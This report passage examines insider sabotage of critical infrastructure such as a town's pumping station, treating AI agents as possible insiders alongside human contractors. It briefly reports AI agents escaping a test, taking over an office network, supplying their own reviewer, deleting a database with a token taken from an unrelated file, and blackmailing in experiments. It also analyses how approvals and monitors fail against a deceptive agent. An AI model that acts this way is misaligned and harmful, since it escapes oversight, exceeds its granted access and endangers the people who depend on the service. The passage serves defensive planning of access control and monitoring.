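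The uncertain group is more troubling for anyone estimating risk. These systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and according to the SANS report, none of these parties documents whether the combination can control anything. The owner can't sensibly estimate the chance of success without knowing whether the agent has any access to misuse. Finding that out takes less work than refining the other two inputs.

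### Layers of checks

Owners usually try to reduce the chance that sabotage succeeds by adding layers of protection, which the IAEA calls *defence in depth*. Suppose three checks protect the town's water from the contractor's hidden code. A colleague reviews her work, a program compares the installed software with the approved version, and an engineer tests the pumps. Each check catches half of all attempts. If the checks fail independently, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. If all three miss the same half, they catch 50 per cent, the same as one check alone.

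Real checks probably fall between these extremes. The table shows what happens if some attempts are invisible to every check, while each check still catches half of all attempts and the checks are otherwise independent.

| Attempts invisible to every check | Caught by one check | Caught by three | Caught by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| A quarter | 50% | 72% | 75% |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

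In the middle row, the last seven checks add only three percentage points. An owner in that position should look for a different kind of check rather than add more of the same.

When several checks miss the same sabotage, the cause is often something they all depend on, such as an approved version of the software that already contains the hidden code. A pump test may miss the code too, because the code has not yet taken effect. The detection rate of a single check does not reveal these shared failures, so an owner has to test the checks together on the same sabotage attempts.

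### Inspections and delay

If each of ten independent inspections has a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden device, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent.

That figure holds only if the inspectors look in the right place. If nobody ever opens the cabinet that contains the device, the chance of finding it is zero, however many inspections there are. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the device is somewhere the inspections do not cover, ten inspections have only about a 62 per cent chance of finding it, and further inspections cannot raise this above 70 per cent. Inspections are also less independent than the formula requires when the same person uses the same checklist each month, because anything missing from the checklist is left out every time.

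The number of inspections depends on how long the device stays dormant. Ten monthly inspections take most of a year, but code that takes effect after three months will undergo only about three, which together have a 49 per cent chance of finding it. Davis Lu's crashing code gave his employer five weeks' warning before the lockout, enough time for one monthly inspection or perhaps two. Weekly inspections over those five weeks would have a 67 per cent chance of finding a device if they were as thorough as the monthly ones, though hurried staff may not manage that.

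A useful model counts only the inspections that leave enough time for a repair, because finding the device does not prevent a failure if staff have no time to act. At Maroochy, sewage overflowed ten days after investigators had confirmed that a person was causing the faults. If replacing a controller safely takes two weeks, an inspection less than two weeks before the failure may only give staff time to prepare for it.

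Physical barriers work by slowing the attacker down. A thick door is useful against an outsider if breaking through it takes longer than the guards take to arrive, but an insider with a valid badge can open it in seconds. The IAEA says that someone with privileged access to computer systems may be able to compromise equipment in separate buildings remotely and at the same time. It advises owners of such systems to put more effort into prevention, and still more into detection and response. The same advice applies to AI agents, which usually have valid credentials and can send commands to many machines at once.

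### Comparing risk with and without AI

Few researchers have tried to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), led by the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the first systematic attempts. AI developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when it crosses a threshold. The paper criticises this practice because it doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

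With help from four cyber security experts, the researchers chose nine scenarios, each representing a type of attack. They graded attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs up to the highest-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber abilities. In one scenario, attackers at the fourth level disrupt infrastructure. For each scenario, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from a success. They multiplied these four factors to get the expected damage in a year. They divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and estimated the chance that an attacker gets through each step.

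The researchers first estimated a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, using threat reports, past cases and a review by one expert per scenario. Experts then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which tests models on flaws in real software.

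Nine experts did this for one of the scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. This is a *Delphi study*, a standard way of collecting expert judgement. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates for all the scenarios. Each estimate came with a range. A computer drew a random value from each range, calculated the total damage, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. This procedure is called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

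An invented infrastructure scenario shows how the comparison works.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 4 | 5 | × 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 0.8 | × 1.6 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Loss from a success | $500 million | $600 million | × 1.2 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $72 million | × 3.6 |

The expected loss more than triples even though no single factor doubles. Murray and colleagues similarly found in their own models that all four factors contributed to the increase and none played the key role across the scenarios. The AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate rose further under the assumption that AI could reliably solve every benchmark task.

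Dividing an attack into steps also shows why insiders are dangerous. Suppose an outsider must complete five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. An insider whose access lets them skip the first two steps succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60 per cent, the outsider's chance rises to about 8 per cent and the insider's to about 22 per cent. The outsider's chance grows by a larger proportion, but the insider is still far more likely to succeed.

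### How far to trust the estimates

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and their results support this. Their experts varied widely in confidence and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI systems.

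The language models gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but often predicted smaller increases in the estimated quantities. They were also more confident than the human experts, especially about highly capable AI. That confidence deserves little weight because simulated experts that run on the same model learned from the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have worked on different attacks. One human expert checked all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values, but may have had trouble judging which of several plausible values was right.

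The estimates are also dated, because the paper's "state of the art" is that of 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's practice office network. In principle, researchers can update the estimates by entering a new benchmark score and reading off a new risk. But once a model can solve every task in a benchmark, its score cannot rise further, even if the model keeps improving.

The paper's largest gap for insider sabotage is that it models only people who misuse AI to attack computer systems. It can help estimate the risk from a malicious AI operator, but not from a misaligned agent that already has a login. Estimating the agent's risk would also require a different baseline, because without the agent the water company would still need somebody to adjust the pumps, and that person might have a motive for sabotage, such as a pay dispute. The right comparison is with the risk from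 the contractor the agent replaced, after allowing for any new harm the agent makes possible.

### AI as an attacker on its own host

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue for studying that missing case. They interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop to rank the work most needed in AI security. More than 20 people contributed. One proposal is to build threat models and tests for what they call "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. It ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

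The ranking reflects what a small group of specialists thought in interviews and a workshop. Some of the authors have a financial interest in the result. Three work for Irregular, which tests AI models for developers and governments and also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-founded a company that makes tools for supervising AI agents. The authors disclosed these interests, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for signs of bias.

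The case for the work doesn't depend on the vote, because OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, and an isolation plan that considered only outside hackers would have done little to stop them. In the proposal, "host" means the computers an AI system runs on, which may be in a data centre far from any pump. But the owner of a pumping station can ask similar questions. What can the agent change, including its own permissions and the logs of its actions? Which people will carry out its requests? If it tried to stop the pumps, which safeguards would still work without its cooperation?

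A company can answer most of these questions without deciding whether the agent would ever attempt sabotage. As with a design basis threat, the company assumes a hostile agent with the real agent's access and the best hacking ability seen in tests, then checks whether the station would survive an attack. The company doesn't have to estimate the likelihood of an attack, the hardest number in the risk formula, but it may spend heavily on defending against one that never comes.

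### Few cases

All these methods suffer from a shortage of cases. *Identifying Adversarial Cyber Activity in Operational Technology* describes a model that infers what an attacker is doing from the traces left in a system. Its builders found only limited public data, so they combined reports of 27 attacks with the judgement of a panel of experts. Twenty-seven attacks may be enough to learn which methods attackers tend to combine, but not to estimate how often a typical plant will be attacked, since that also requires a count of the plants that were not. The 2005 study of 49 insider incidents has the same limitation.

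Years without an incident are weaker evidence of low risk than people tend to assume. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Suppose 500 similar stations have each run for two years without sabotage, giving 1,000 station-years. The rate could be as high as 0.003 per station per year, three times the figure in the worked example, and an owner who used this upper limit would triple the estimated risk.

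Testing has the same problem with rare failures. An AI agent that performs 100 tasks a day performs 36,500 a year, so a 0.001 chance of sabotage in a year means about one act of sabotage in 36.5 million tasks. To show that an agent was at least that safe, a tester would need roughly 110 million realistic trials without a failure. Several thousand trials can reveal a common fault, and owners should run them, but no practical amount of testing will show that an agent is as trustworthy as the formula seems to require.

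### Insiders who adapt

Unlike a flood, a saboteur may choose where to strike. The IAEA points out that insiders can select the most vulnerable target and the best time to act. Suppose there are ten ways to disable a station, nine with a 5 per cent chance of success and one with a 40 per cent chance. The average is 8.5 per cent, but a contractor with eight years' experience will probably know which one is the weakest point, so the estimate for her should be 40 per cent. Better protection against the other nine would lower the average without reducing her chance of success.

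Attackers also adapt, so changing one factor in the formula can change the others, which the formula assumes stay fixed. If a safeguard halves the chance of success at the controller, some attackers will give up and others will target the supplier instead. An AI system may adapt without intending to attack, because it looks for another way to finish its task when one is blocked. The IAEA's approach is to include the insider's possible countermeasures in each scenario, and to repeat the evaluation when the threat, the safeguards or the site's operations change. A new version of an AI agent should count as such a change.

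Critics can fairly call these estimates expert guesses stated too precisely. Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "serious". Numbers are also more reliable for comparing safeguards than for measuring the total risk. If one safeguard halves an attempt's chance of success and another at the same price cuts it by a tenth, the first is the better purchase however often attempts occur. Whether either is worth the money still depends on how often they occur. The estimates can therefore help an owner decide how to divide a security budget, but they are a poor guide to how large it should be.

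### Whether human insiders matter more than AI

The Blaze's opinion column *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee to cripple America* (2026) argues that politicians worry too much about AI and too little about employees. It relies on a 2026 paper from Michigan Technological University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn, *The Emerging Landscape of Cyberthreats in SCADA Deployment*, by Chee-Wooi Ten and colleagues. (SCADA systems let staff monitor and control distant equipment from one place.) A release from the journal's publisher, KeAi Publishing, *How insider threats reshape cybersecurity risks in power grids*, describes a comparison between insiders and outsiders but does not mention AI, so the comparison with AI seems to be the columnist's own.

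The Michigan researchers modelled a power transmission system as a set of states, such as healthy, impaired and attacked. They used the probabilities of moving between states to calculate how likely each state is in the long run, and weighed its consequences. They found that attacks with inside help could reach the most damaging states in fewer and more probable steps.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an outsider breaks into a utility's office network in 2 per cent of months, and one break-in in six leads to a power cut. Outsiders then cause a power cut in about 0.3 per cent of months. Suppose malicious insiders act in only 1 per cent of months but always succeed, because they already have access to the controls. They then cause about three times as many power cuts as outsiders, with half as many attacks. Insiders also leave fewer traces beforehand, and the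 Michigan researchers warn that fewer visible steps do not necessarily mean a lower risk.

This supports the column's claim that insiders are more likely to succeed than outsiders, but it doesn't show that people are more dangerous than AI. The advantage in the model comes from access, and an AI agent that can send commands to a controller has the same access. If anything, the paper gives owners a reason to worry about such agents. The column's main example is also poorly chosen, since it describes attacks on internet-connected equipment at American water utilities, which nobody has traced to an insider.

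The column may still be right about the present. In every known case of sabotage with a hidden device in this report, the saboteur was a person, and far more people than AI agents have had access to critical equipment over the years. An owner who had to choose today between checking departing employees' accounts and preparing for a misaligned agent should probably start with the accounts, unless it has already given an agent control of its pumps. The choice is less clear when the two threats overlap, as when an angry clerk gets an AI agent to stop the pumps.

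The Michigan team also simulated several safeguards. The best overall was *zero-trust segmentation*, which divides a network into zones and checks every request to cross between them, even from trusted users. It cut the model's measure of exposure to computer compromise by 68.55 per cent, but improved the overall score by only 7.6 per cent. Special workstations for privileged users did more to stop computer attacks from reaching physical equipment, reducing that exposure by 45.58 per cent. These figures come from a simulation, and their decimal places don't indicate how precisely anyone could predict the results on a real grid.

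No safeguard did well against every threat, and the preferred one depended on the assumed mix of outsiders, insiders and attacks through suppliers. Owners rarely know that mix, but they can run the model with several different mixes and favour safeguards that do reasonably well in most of them, even if those safeguards never rank first.

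## What access control can prevent

The contractor who planted code at the pumping station had passed every check the water company made: a background check, a badge check at the gate and a password check at the controller. *Access control* means deciding who or what may reach a place, a machine or a piece of information. It works best against people who, unlike her, have no reason to be at the controller. Her case, from hiring to her last day, and that of the AI agent that took over part of her job illustrate most of the controls an infrastructure owner can use.

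### Vetting

Vetting is an employer's check on a person's identity, work history, criminal record and sometimes finances. It can catch an applicant who uses a false name or hides a conviction. It would have found nothing against the contractor, whose quarrel over pay came eight years later. Martin and Mercer write that human insiders who turn hostile usually do so after joining, so most people who later commit sabotage will pass vetting.

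Applicants who already mean harm are also hard to identify by vetting because they are so rare. Suppose one of 1,000 applicants over the years is a saboteur. If vetting has a 50 per cent chance of flagging him and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest applicants, it will flag about 20 honest people. Rejecting everyone flagged would halve the risk from hostile applicants but also turn away those 20, so a flag is usually a better reason for an interview than for a refusal. Repeating the checks every few years can reveal new debts or arrests, but outside records won't show a grievance over pay.

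Testing before deployment is the nearest thing to vetting for an AI agent, but an agent may pass the tests and then behave differently at work. An owner may also acquire an AI system without noticing. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published guidance with seven other agencies on using AI in OT. The agencies point out that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and that it may need an internet connection to work. They advise owners to require suppliers by contract to disclose such features, explain where the models run, and let the owner switch the features off.

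### The gate and the zones behind it

A search at the gate works best against physical devices. A thorough one at Koeberg might have found Rodney Wilkinson's bombs. A search does little to stop malicious software, because a guard can't tell what is on the laptop a contractor brings in every month. The company could ban outside laptops and keep its own maintenance computer on site. That would keep out malicious code that someone else had put on the contractor's laptop, but the contractor could still type in her own.

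An AI agent takes in emails, manuals, sensor readings and the output of other programs, any of which could contain planted instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checks wherever information enters or leaves the system, and a list of approved tools and versions. They claim only that filtering inputs can partially reduce the common risks. A hostile instruction is hard to filter out of a document like a maintenance manual, which consists largely of legitimate instructions.

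The owner can divide the site and its network into zones, so that a badge for the pump hall doesn't open the chemical store and a billing login doesn't give access to the controllers. Zones limit how much damage one insider can do and how far a stranger can get with a stolen password. They don't protect a controller from the people who work in its zone. They also do less against an AI agent that can send work orders, because the plumber who carries out an order can enter the zone with his own badge.

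### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is the rule that each person or system gets only the access its task requires. Suppose 200 people at the water company have accounts that can change the controller's software, but only 12 need them. Closing the other 188 accounts cuts the number of people who could plant code there by 94 per cent. The remaining 12 are no more trustworthy than before, but they are few enough for the company to supervise closely.

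The rule applies to time as well. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with partner agencies in January 2026, recommends *just-in-time access*, meaning a connection that works only when someone needs it. If the contractor's visits last four hours a month, her password needs to work for 48 hours a year, or about half of 1 per cent of the time. A thief who stole it would usually be unable to use it. But the contractor planted her code during a scheduled visit, when her password would have worked.

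Owners often don't know exactly what access a job requires, and if they remove too much, staff will find ways around the limits. An engineer who can't restart a failed pump will borrow a colleague's password, and from then on the records will show the wrong person. A better arrangement is an emergency login that works immediately but alerts a manager whenever someone uses it.

The company could let the AI agent change pump speed within a range that engineers have set, but not let it stop the last running pump. The controller or the network should enforce these limits, because an agent may misread a written instruction or ignore it. At an industry event that MeriTalk covered, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said, "Don't rely on the instructions you've given AI to provide the guardrails". Illumio sells the kind of network restrictions he recommends, but tests support his point.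 In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, explicit instructions reduced blackmail by AI models but did not eliminate it.

### Approval of changes

The contractor could write new software for the controller and install it in the same visit. Under separation of duties, she would write the update, an engineer at the water company would read and test it, and someone else would install it.

A digital signature can make the division hard to evade. The engineer signs the approved file with a secret key, and the controller rejects any file that lacks a valid signature or has changed since it was signed. If a controller is too old to check signatures, as many are, the company has to control the computer that loads the software instead.

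The arrangement works only if the engineer reads the update closely enough to notice a few lines of malicious code before he signs it. A contractor with eight years on the site may also know the software better than anyone there who could review it, and small utilities can solve that problem only by paying for an outside reviewer.

For AI systems, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests using separate agents for planning, reading data and taking action, none of which can change its own permissions. At the pumping station, no single agent would then both read emails and have access to the pumps. An instruction planted in an email would affect the pumps only if the agent that read it passed it on and the agent with access to the pumps followed it. Separating the agents gives less protection against a hidden fault in the model if they all run on the same one.

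### The two-person rule in numbers

The two-person rule goes further than separation of duties by requiring two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. American nuclear weapons units have long used a version of it.

If one worker in 1,000 is malicious, a job that needs one person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to a saboteur. If the job needs two people and the company picks them independently, the chance that both are malicious is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

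That figure holds only if malicious people don't find each other. Two workers may share a grievance, a family or a foreign paymaster, and one saboteur may recruit another. If a malicious worker's partner is also malicious 2 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 1 in 50,000.

The figure also assumes that an honest partner always notices sabotage and stops it. Pairing people doubles the chance that a job includes somebody malicious, to about 1 in 500. If, one time in ten, the honest partner looks away, defers to a senior colleague or doesn't understand what he is seeing, sabotage gets through on about 1 job in 5,000. If he misses half of all attempts, the pair is no safer than one person working alone.

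| Who does the job | Chance that sabotage could get through |
|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two people, independent, and an honest partner always stops it | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same, but a saboteur's partner is also malicious 2% of the time | 1 in 50,000 |
| Two people, independent, and an honest partner misses one attempt in ten | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Two people, independent, and an honest partner misses half | 1 in 1,000 |
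| Two copies of an AI model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw | 1 in 1,000 |

On these numbers, an owner gains more from making the second person attentive than from trying to prevent conspiracies. The second person should understand the work well enough to object, and shouldn't report to the first. Changing the pairs from time to time makes it less likely that partners will become friends and stop checking. The owner can also let the second person refuse an action but not carry one out, which avoids doubling the number of potential saboteurs. If the partner misses one attempt in ten, this restriction lowers the chance of successful sabotage from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

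Two copies of one AI model don't count as two people, because they share any hidden flaw. The chance that both are unsafe is 1 in 1,000, the same as for one copy. A second copy may still catch some ordinary mistakes, because language models usually choose words with some randomness, so the two won't make all the same mistakes.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise owners to let several AI agents approve actions of moderate stakes, and to also require a person's approval when the stakes are high. Relying on agents alone is sensible if "moderate" means actions like booking a repair, but unwise if it includes any action that could cut off a town's water. The same guidance warns that one compromised agent can exploit the trust that other agents place in it.

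A person and an AI agent don't count as two approvers either if the person can instruct the agent, because one human then controls both approvals. The system must also confirm that the second approver exists, since in AISI's July incident an agent supplied its own reviewer.

### The last day

When a worker leaves, the company should cancel their badge, passwords and remote connections, and change any password they shared with others. The NCSC also recommends that owners review a person's access whenever their role changes. Otherwise, someone who moves from the pump crew to the planning office keeps their old permissions and gains new ones, and after enough moves a long-serving employee can access almost everything.

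Removing access promptly would have blocked the method that about a quarter of the insiders in the 2005 study used, but it would not have stopped the contractor's code, which was already in place. A company that expects an employee to leave on bad terms should therefore reduce the employee's access before discussing dismissal, or at least require a second person for every change from then on.

AI agents rarely have a set end date. When a project ends and the staff move on, the agent's login keeps working because nobody has the job of cancelling it. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of a task. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends a register of approved agents that the company regularly compares with the agents actually running. If the register lists 12 agents and 15 are running, the company should block the three unregistered ones before finding out what they do.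 ASD (2026) added in July that oversight may include a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Staff at a pumping station need to know in advance who will run the pumps if they stop the agent.

### A login of the agent's own

Companies often let an AI agent use an employee's login because this is quick to set up. The log then can't show whether the employee or the agent took an action, such as stopping a pump. The agent can also do everything the employee can, including things unrelated to its task.

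The joint guidance on agentic AI recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a cryptographic key that proves which agent is acting. Investigators can then trace an action to one agent, and staff can cut off that agent without locking out anyone else. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly want logs from operational technology to distinguish AI systems from people and ordinary machines.

Even with separate identities, the system has to check who is asking. Otherwise the angry billing clerk, who had no access to the pumps, could still stop them by asking an agent that did. If the agent may do for the clerk only what he may do himself, his request will fail. The system has to check again at every request, because permissions can change while an agent is running. In an invented example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent keeps using an old approval after an attacker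 has taken over one of its components. As a result, it allows access to accounts that a fresh check would have protected.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief or a careless agent can do with a login. When an agent needs to adjust pump 2, the system issues a credential that works only for that pump and expires after, for example, ten minutes. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the company's database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. If that token had expired with its original task, it would probably have been useless by then. Short-lived credentials offer little protection against a misaligned agent that is still authorized to do the work, because it can request a new one whenever it has a plausible reason.

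### Reading without writing

An owner can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent no way to send commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend designs in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system that has no standing connection back in. Their example is a program that uses plant data to predict when equipment will need maintenance. It can't change settings, and people decide whether to follow its advice.

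At the pumping station, the controllers would send their readings to a database, which would pass a copy to a server between the plant and the office network. The agent would read the copy. For sites at high risk, the NCSC suggests a *data diode*, hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A mistaken setting can change what a firewall lets through, but it can't reverse a diode. The diode guarantees only the direction of travel, and the NCSC cautions that a boundary needs other protections too.

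A read-only connection stops an AI agent from directly operating equipment, whether the agent is compromised, misaligned or mistaken about which tank is which. But an agent that can't close a valve can still wrongly recommend closing it, and an engineer who has followed its last 300 recommendations may follow the next one. The agent can also leak the station's drawings to someone who wants to attack the station.

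The main drawback of a read-only agent is that it can't adjust the pumps, which is what the company bought it to do. CISA and ASD's ACSC don't rule out AI that controls equipment, but they advise owners to limit such control unless a person is involved in the decision. They also say that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in OT. If staff ran a pumping station safely before the agent arrived, the saving in electricity would have to be large to justify letting a language model write to the controllers. A hydraulic model with fixed rules might achieve most of that saving.

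### Which rules are binding

The guidance on AI in OT is voluntary, and the NCSC describes its connectivity principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. Some sectors have binding rules, but these were written mainly for people.

American nuclear power plants have some of the strictest access controls. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant's owner to check a worker's identity, employment, credit, character and criminal history, and to arrange a psychological assessment, before the worker may enter the protected parts of the plant unescorted. Staff must report worrying behaviour by colleagues. The owner repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for some sensitive jobs. Guards search people, vehicles and packages on the way in. At least every 31 days, a manager must re-approve the list of people who may enter the areas with the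 most important safety equipment. An executive order of May 2025 told the commission to overhaul its regulations, including those on security, so these rules may change.

Owners of North America's bulk power system must follow the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) or face fines. Before giving a worker access to the more important control systems, the owner must check the worker's identity and review seven years of criminal history, and must repeat these checks at least every seven years. When someone leaves, the owner has 24 hours to remove their remote access and their ability to enter unescorted. Owners must also record how these systems are configured, and authorise and document changes. Less important systems have lighter rules, and the standards generally don't cover the local lines that deliver power to homes.

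Australia's rules require infrastructure owners to identify their critical components and the workers essential to them, according to the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre. An American water company serving a town of 40,000 has much looser obligations. A 2018 law requires it to assess its risks, including malicious acts, every five years, but sets no vetting standard and no deadline for cancelling a password.

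The American personnel rules for nuclear plants and the grid refer to individuals, so giving an AI agent a login doesn't trigger a background check or the 24-hour deadline. NERC's rule on changes is more useful because it requires the owner to authorise a change to a controller whether a person or a program makes it. Regulators who want to cover AI agents soon could start with rules like this, which don't require them to decide what an agent is.

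### CISA's revised guide

CISA's voluntary *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* is the main American reference for owners outside the regulated sectors. The 2020 edition set out a programme in four parts: defining the threat, detecting and identifying it, assessing it and managing it. The revision of 9 September 2026 is shorter and has new material on access control, visitor screening, remote work and employees who leave on bad terms, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists controlling and tracking access, to limit both deliberate and accidental harm, among the marks of a good programme. The guide also recommends approaching people who seem to be moving towards harmful behaviour and trying to help them before they act, which might have done more for the contractor than further access controls.

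The guide's AI material covers people who use AI to manipulate or deceive employees, for instance with a faked call from a manager. A convincing fake can undermine access control by persuading an honest employee to open a door or reset a password. The guide doesn't cover AI agents as insiders, or the logins that belong to software. SecureWorld's headline mentions machine identities, but they came up in comments from security executives in the article, not in the guide. Most of those executives' companies sell products in this area.

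A water company that follows the guide closely could therefore have good procedures for its departing contractor and none for the AI agent that replaces her. To cover both, it would have to combine the guide with the two joint documents on AI, but a small utility with one part-time security manager may not know that all three exist.

### When the job itself requires dangerous access

The main objection to relying on access control is that a malicious insider may need only the access the job requires. The contractor sabotaged the station by changing the controller's software, which was what she had been hired to do. Least privilege could not have prevented the sabotage without also preventing her from doing her job. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre makes the same point about workers with control over a critical component, who can alter or remove parts of it without further oversight.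 Its examples include procurement staff and inventory managers, whom a security manager might not consider dangerous.

Access control can also prevent harmful actions by AI agents. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The first customer had approved the goal but not the method. A booking system that stopped each customer's assistant from changing other customers' places would have prevented the removal, however the assistant had understood its task.

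That example suggests a partial answer to the objection, because the access a job requires depends on how the owner has designed the job. The contractor needed to write software, but someone else could have installed it. The agent needed to vary the speed of the pumps, and it could have done that without permission to stop them all. Redesigning a job costs money and slows the work, so it makes sense to begin with the few actions that could cut off the town's supply or destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

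Some dangerous access will remain after any redesign. Somebody has to be able to shut the station down in an emergency, and that person could also do it out of spite. For the few roles that need such access, the owner has to rely on people noticing the harm and on equipment that limits it.

### When approvals become routine

Human approval is the last safeguard in most of the guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents shouldn't take high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, without it. They also say the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that could make that decision could exempt itself.

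In practice, an operator may receive too many requests to check properly. Suppose the agent at the water company sends its AI operator 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes. She has other work, so she will start approving requests after a glance. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, she will see one about every 50 shifts, after thousands of harmless ones. Blaming her for missing it would be unfair and wouldn't make the next one easier to catch.

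Reliance on AI also weakens the approver's judgement. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lose the skill to run equipment by hand and may miss safety problems that the AI misses. An operator who hasn't adjusted a pump herself for three years will struggle to tell when the agent is adjusting it wrongly. False alarms make this worse by using up her attention.

The company can reduce the number of approval requests by letting the agent act within fixed limits and requiring approval only outside them. If five requests a shift go beyond the limits, the person reviewing them can spend ten minutes on each and still have most of the shift for other work. A program other than the agent should show her the actual command, the current setting and the likely effect on the town. If she reads only the agent's explanation, a deceptive agent can write whatever will persuade her.

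Some changes happen too fast for human approval to help. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem may escalate before staff know about it. Approval can't prevent a pressure surge that has already happened, so an agent shouldn't perform an action that fast unless the equipment has a built-in limit.

The company can also measure whether its approvals work. Airports test their screeners by using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Similarly, a manager could mix 20 harmless but plainly wrong requests into several months of real ones, and block the test requests from reaching the pumps. If the operator approves eight of them, human approval is stopping roughly 60 per cent of bad requests, and the company shouldn't rely on it alone to protect the town's water from the agent.

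## What monitoring can detect

After the contractor got past the access controls, the water company could still stop the sabotage only if it noticed what she had done, or found her code, before the pumps stopped. It could monitor its people, computer activity, water flow through the station, and the equipment.

### Four things to watch

*People's behaviour* can reveal a motive. The contractor's supervisor knew about the quarrel over pay, and a colleague may have heard her threaten to get even. CISA's *Detecting and Identifying Insider Threats* reports that insiders usually act after a deliberate decision rather than on impulse, which gives other people time to notice. It adds that almost everyone goes through stressful events and that most people harm nobody as a result. Behaviour also gives no information about the device, and the company can no longer observe a saboteur who leaves before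 the device activates.

*Computer activity* means logins, commands and changes to files. A log would show that the contractor loaded new software into the controller at 10:40 on 3 March. But she loaded new software every month, so the entry would look normal. Dormant code may produce no further entries until it runs, and a physical device may never produce any. The company should still keep the log, on a machine where the people it covers can't edit it, because investigators could use it to find which other controllers she had changed.

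*The physical process* includes water levels, flow, pressure and the current that each motor draws. Engineers can calculate what these should be. If pumps deliver 200 cubic metres an hour to a tank with a floor of 500 square metres, and the town uses 150, the level should rise by 10 centimetres an hour. If the gauge shows no rise, a pipe is leaking, an instrument is faulty or somebody has interfered. This check can detect a problem caused by a contractor, an AI agent or a worn bearing, but it can't identify which of them caused it. Some of the readings should come from sensors that don't report through the controller, since a corrupted controller may pass on false readings.

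Process monitoring can catch slow damage early, such as gradual wear on a pump, but it detects a sudden shutdown only once the shutdown has begun. A dormant device doesn't change any of the quantities being monitored, so the readings would look normal the day before it caused a shutdown.

*Inspecting the equipment* is the only direct way to find a device that is installed but inactive. Staff can compare the installed software with the approved version, check numbered seals on the cabinets, and compare the parts inside with drawings and photographs from the installation. Each of these checks has gaps. A broken seal shows that someone opened the cabinet, but it may have been a hurried electrician with a good reason. Seals also can't reveal a part that was already inside when staff fitted them. An unlisted component, like the radios that Reuters reported in solar inverters, may result from careless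 paperwork.

Before a hidden device acts, the company depends mainly on the record of changes and on inspection. The two work best together because inspectors can use the record to decide which controllers to open first. A company that spent its whole monitoring budget on watching staff and water levels could easily miss a device in a cabinet.

### One saboteur among 10,000

Monitoring people has the same problem as vetting them, which is that saboteurs are rare. Suppose a utility has 10,000 staff, including one saboteur, and its monitoring system flags 90 per cent of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The system will flag about 100 honest people and, probably, the saboteur. The chance that any flagged person is the saboteur is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99.99), or about 0.9 per cent. A manager who heard that the system was "90 per cent accurate" and dismissed everyone it flagged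 would be wrong about more than 99 per cent of them.

In practice, the situation is usually worse because the system runs all year and keeps producing new false alarms. In most years the utility probably has no saboteur, which would make every flag a false alarm.

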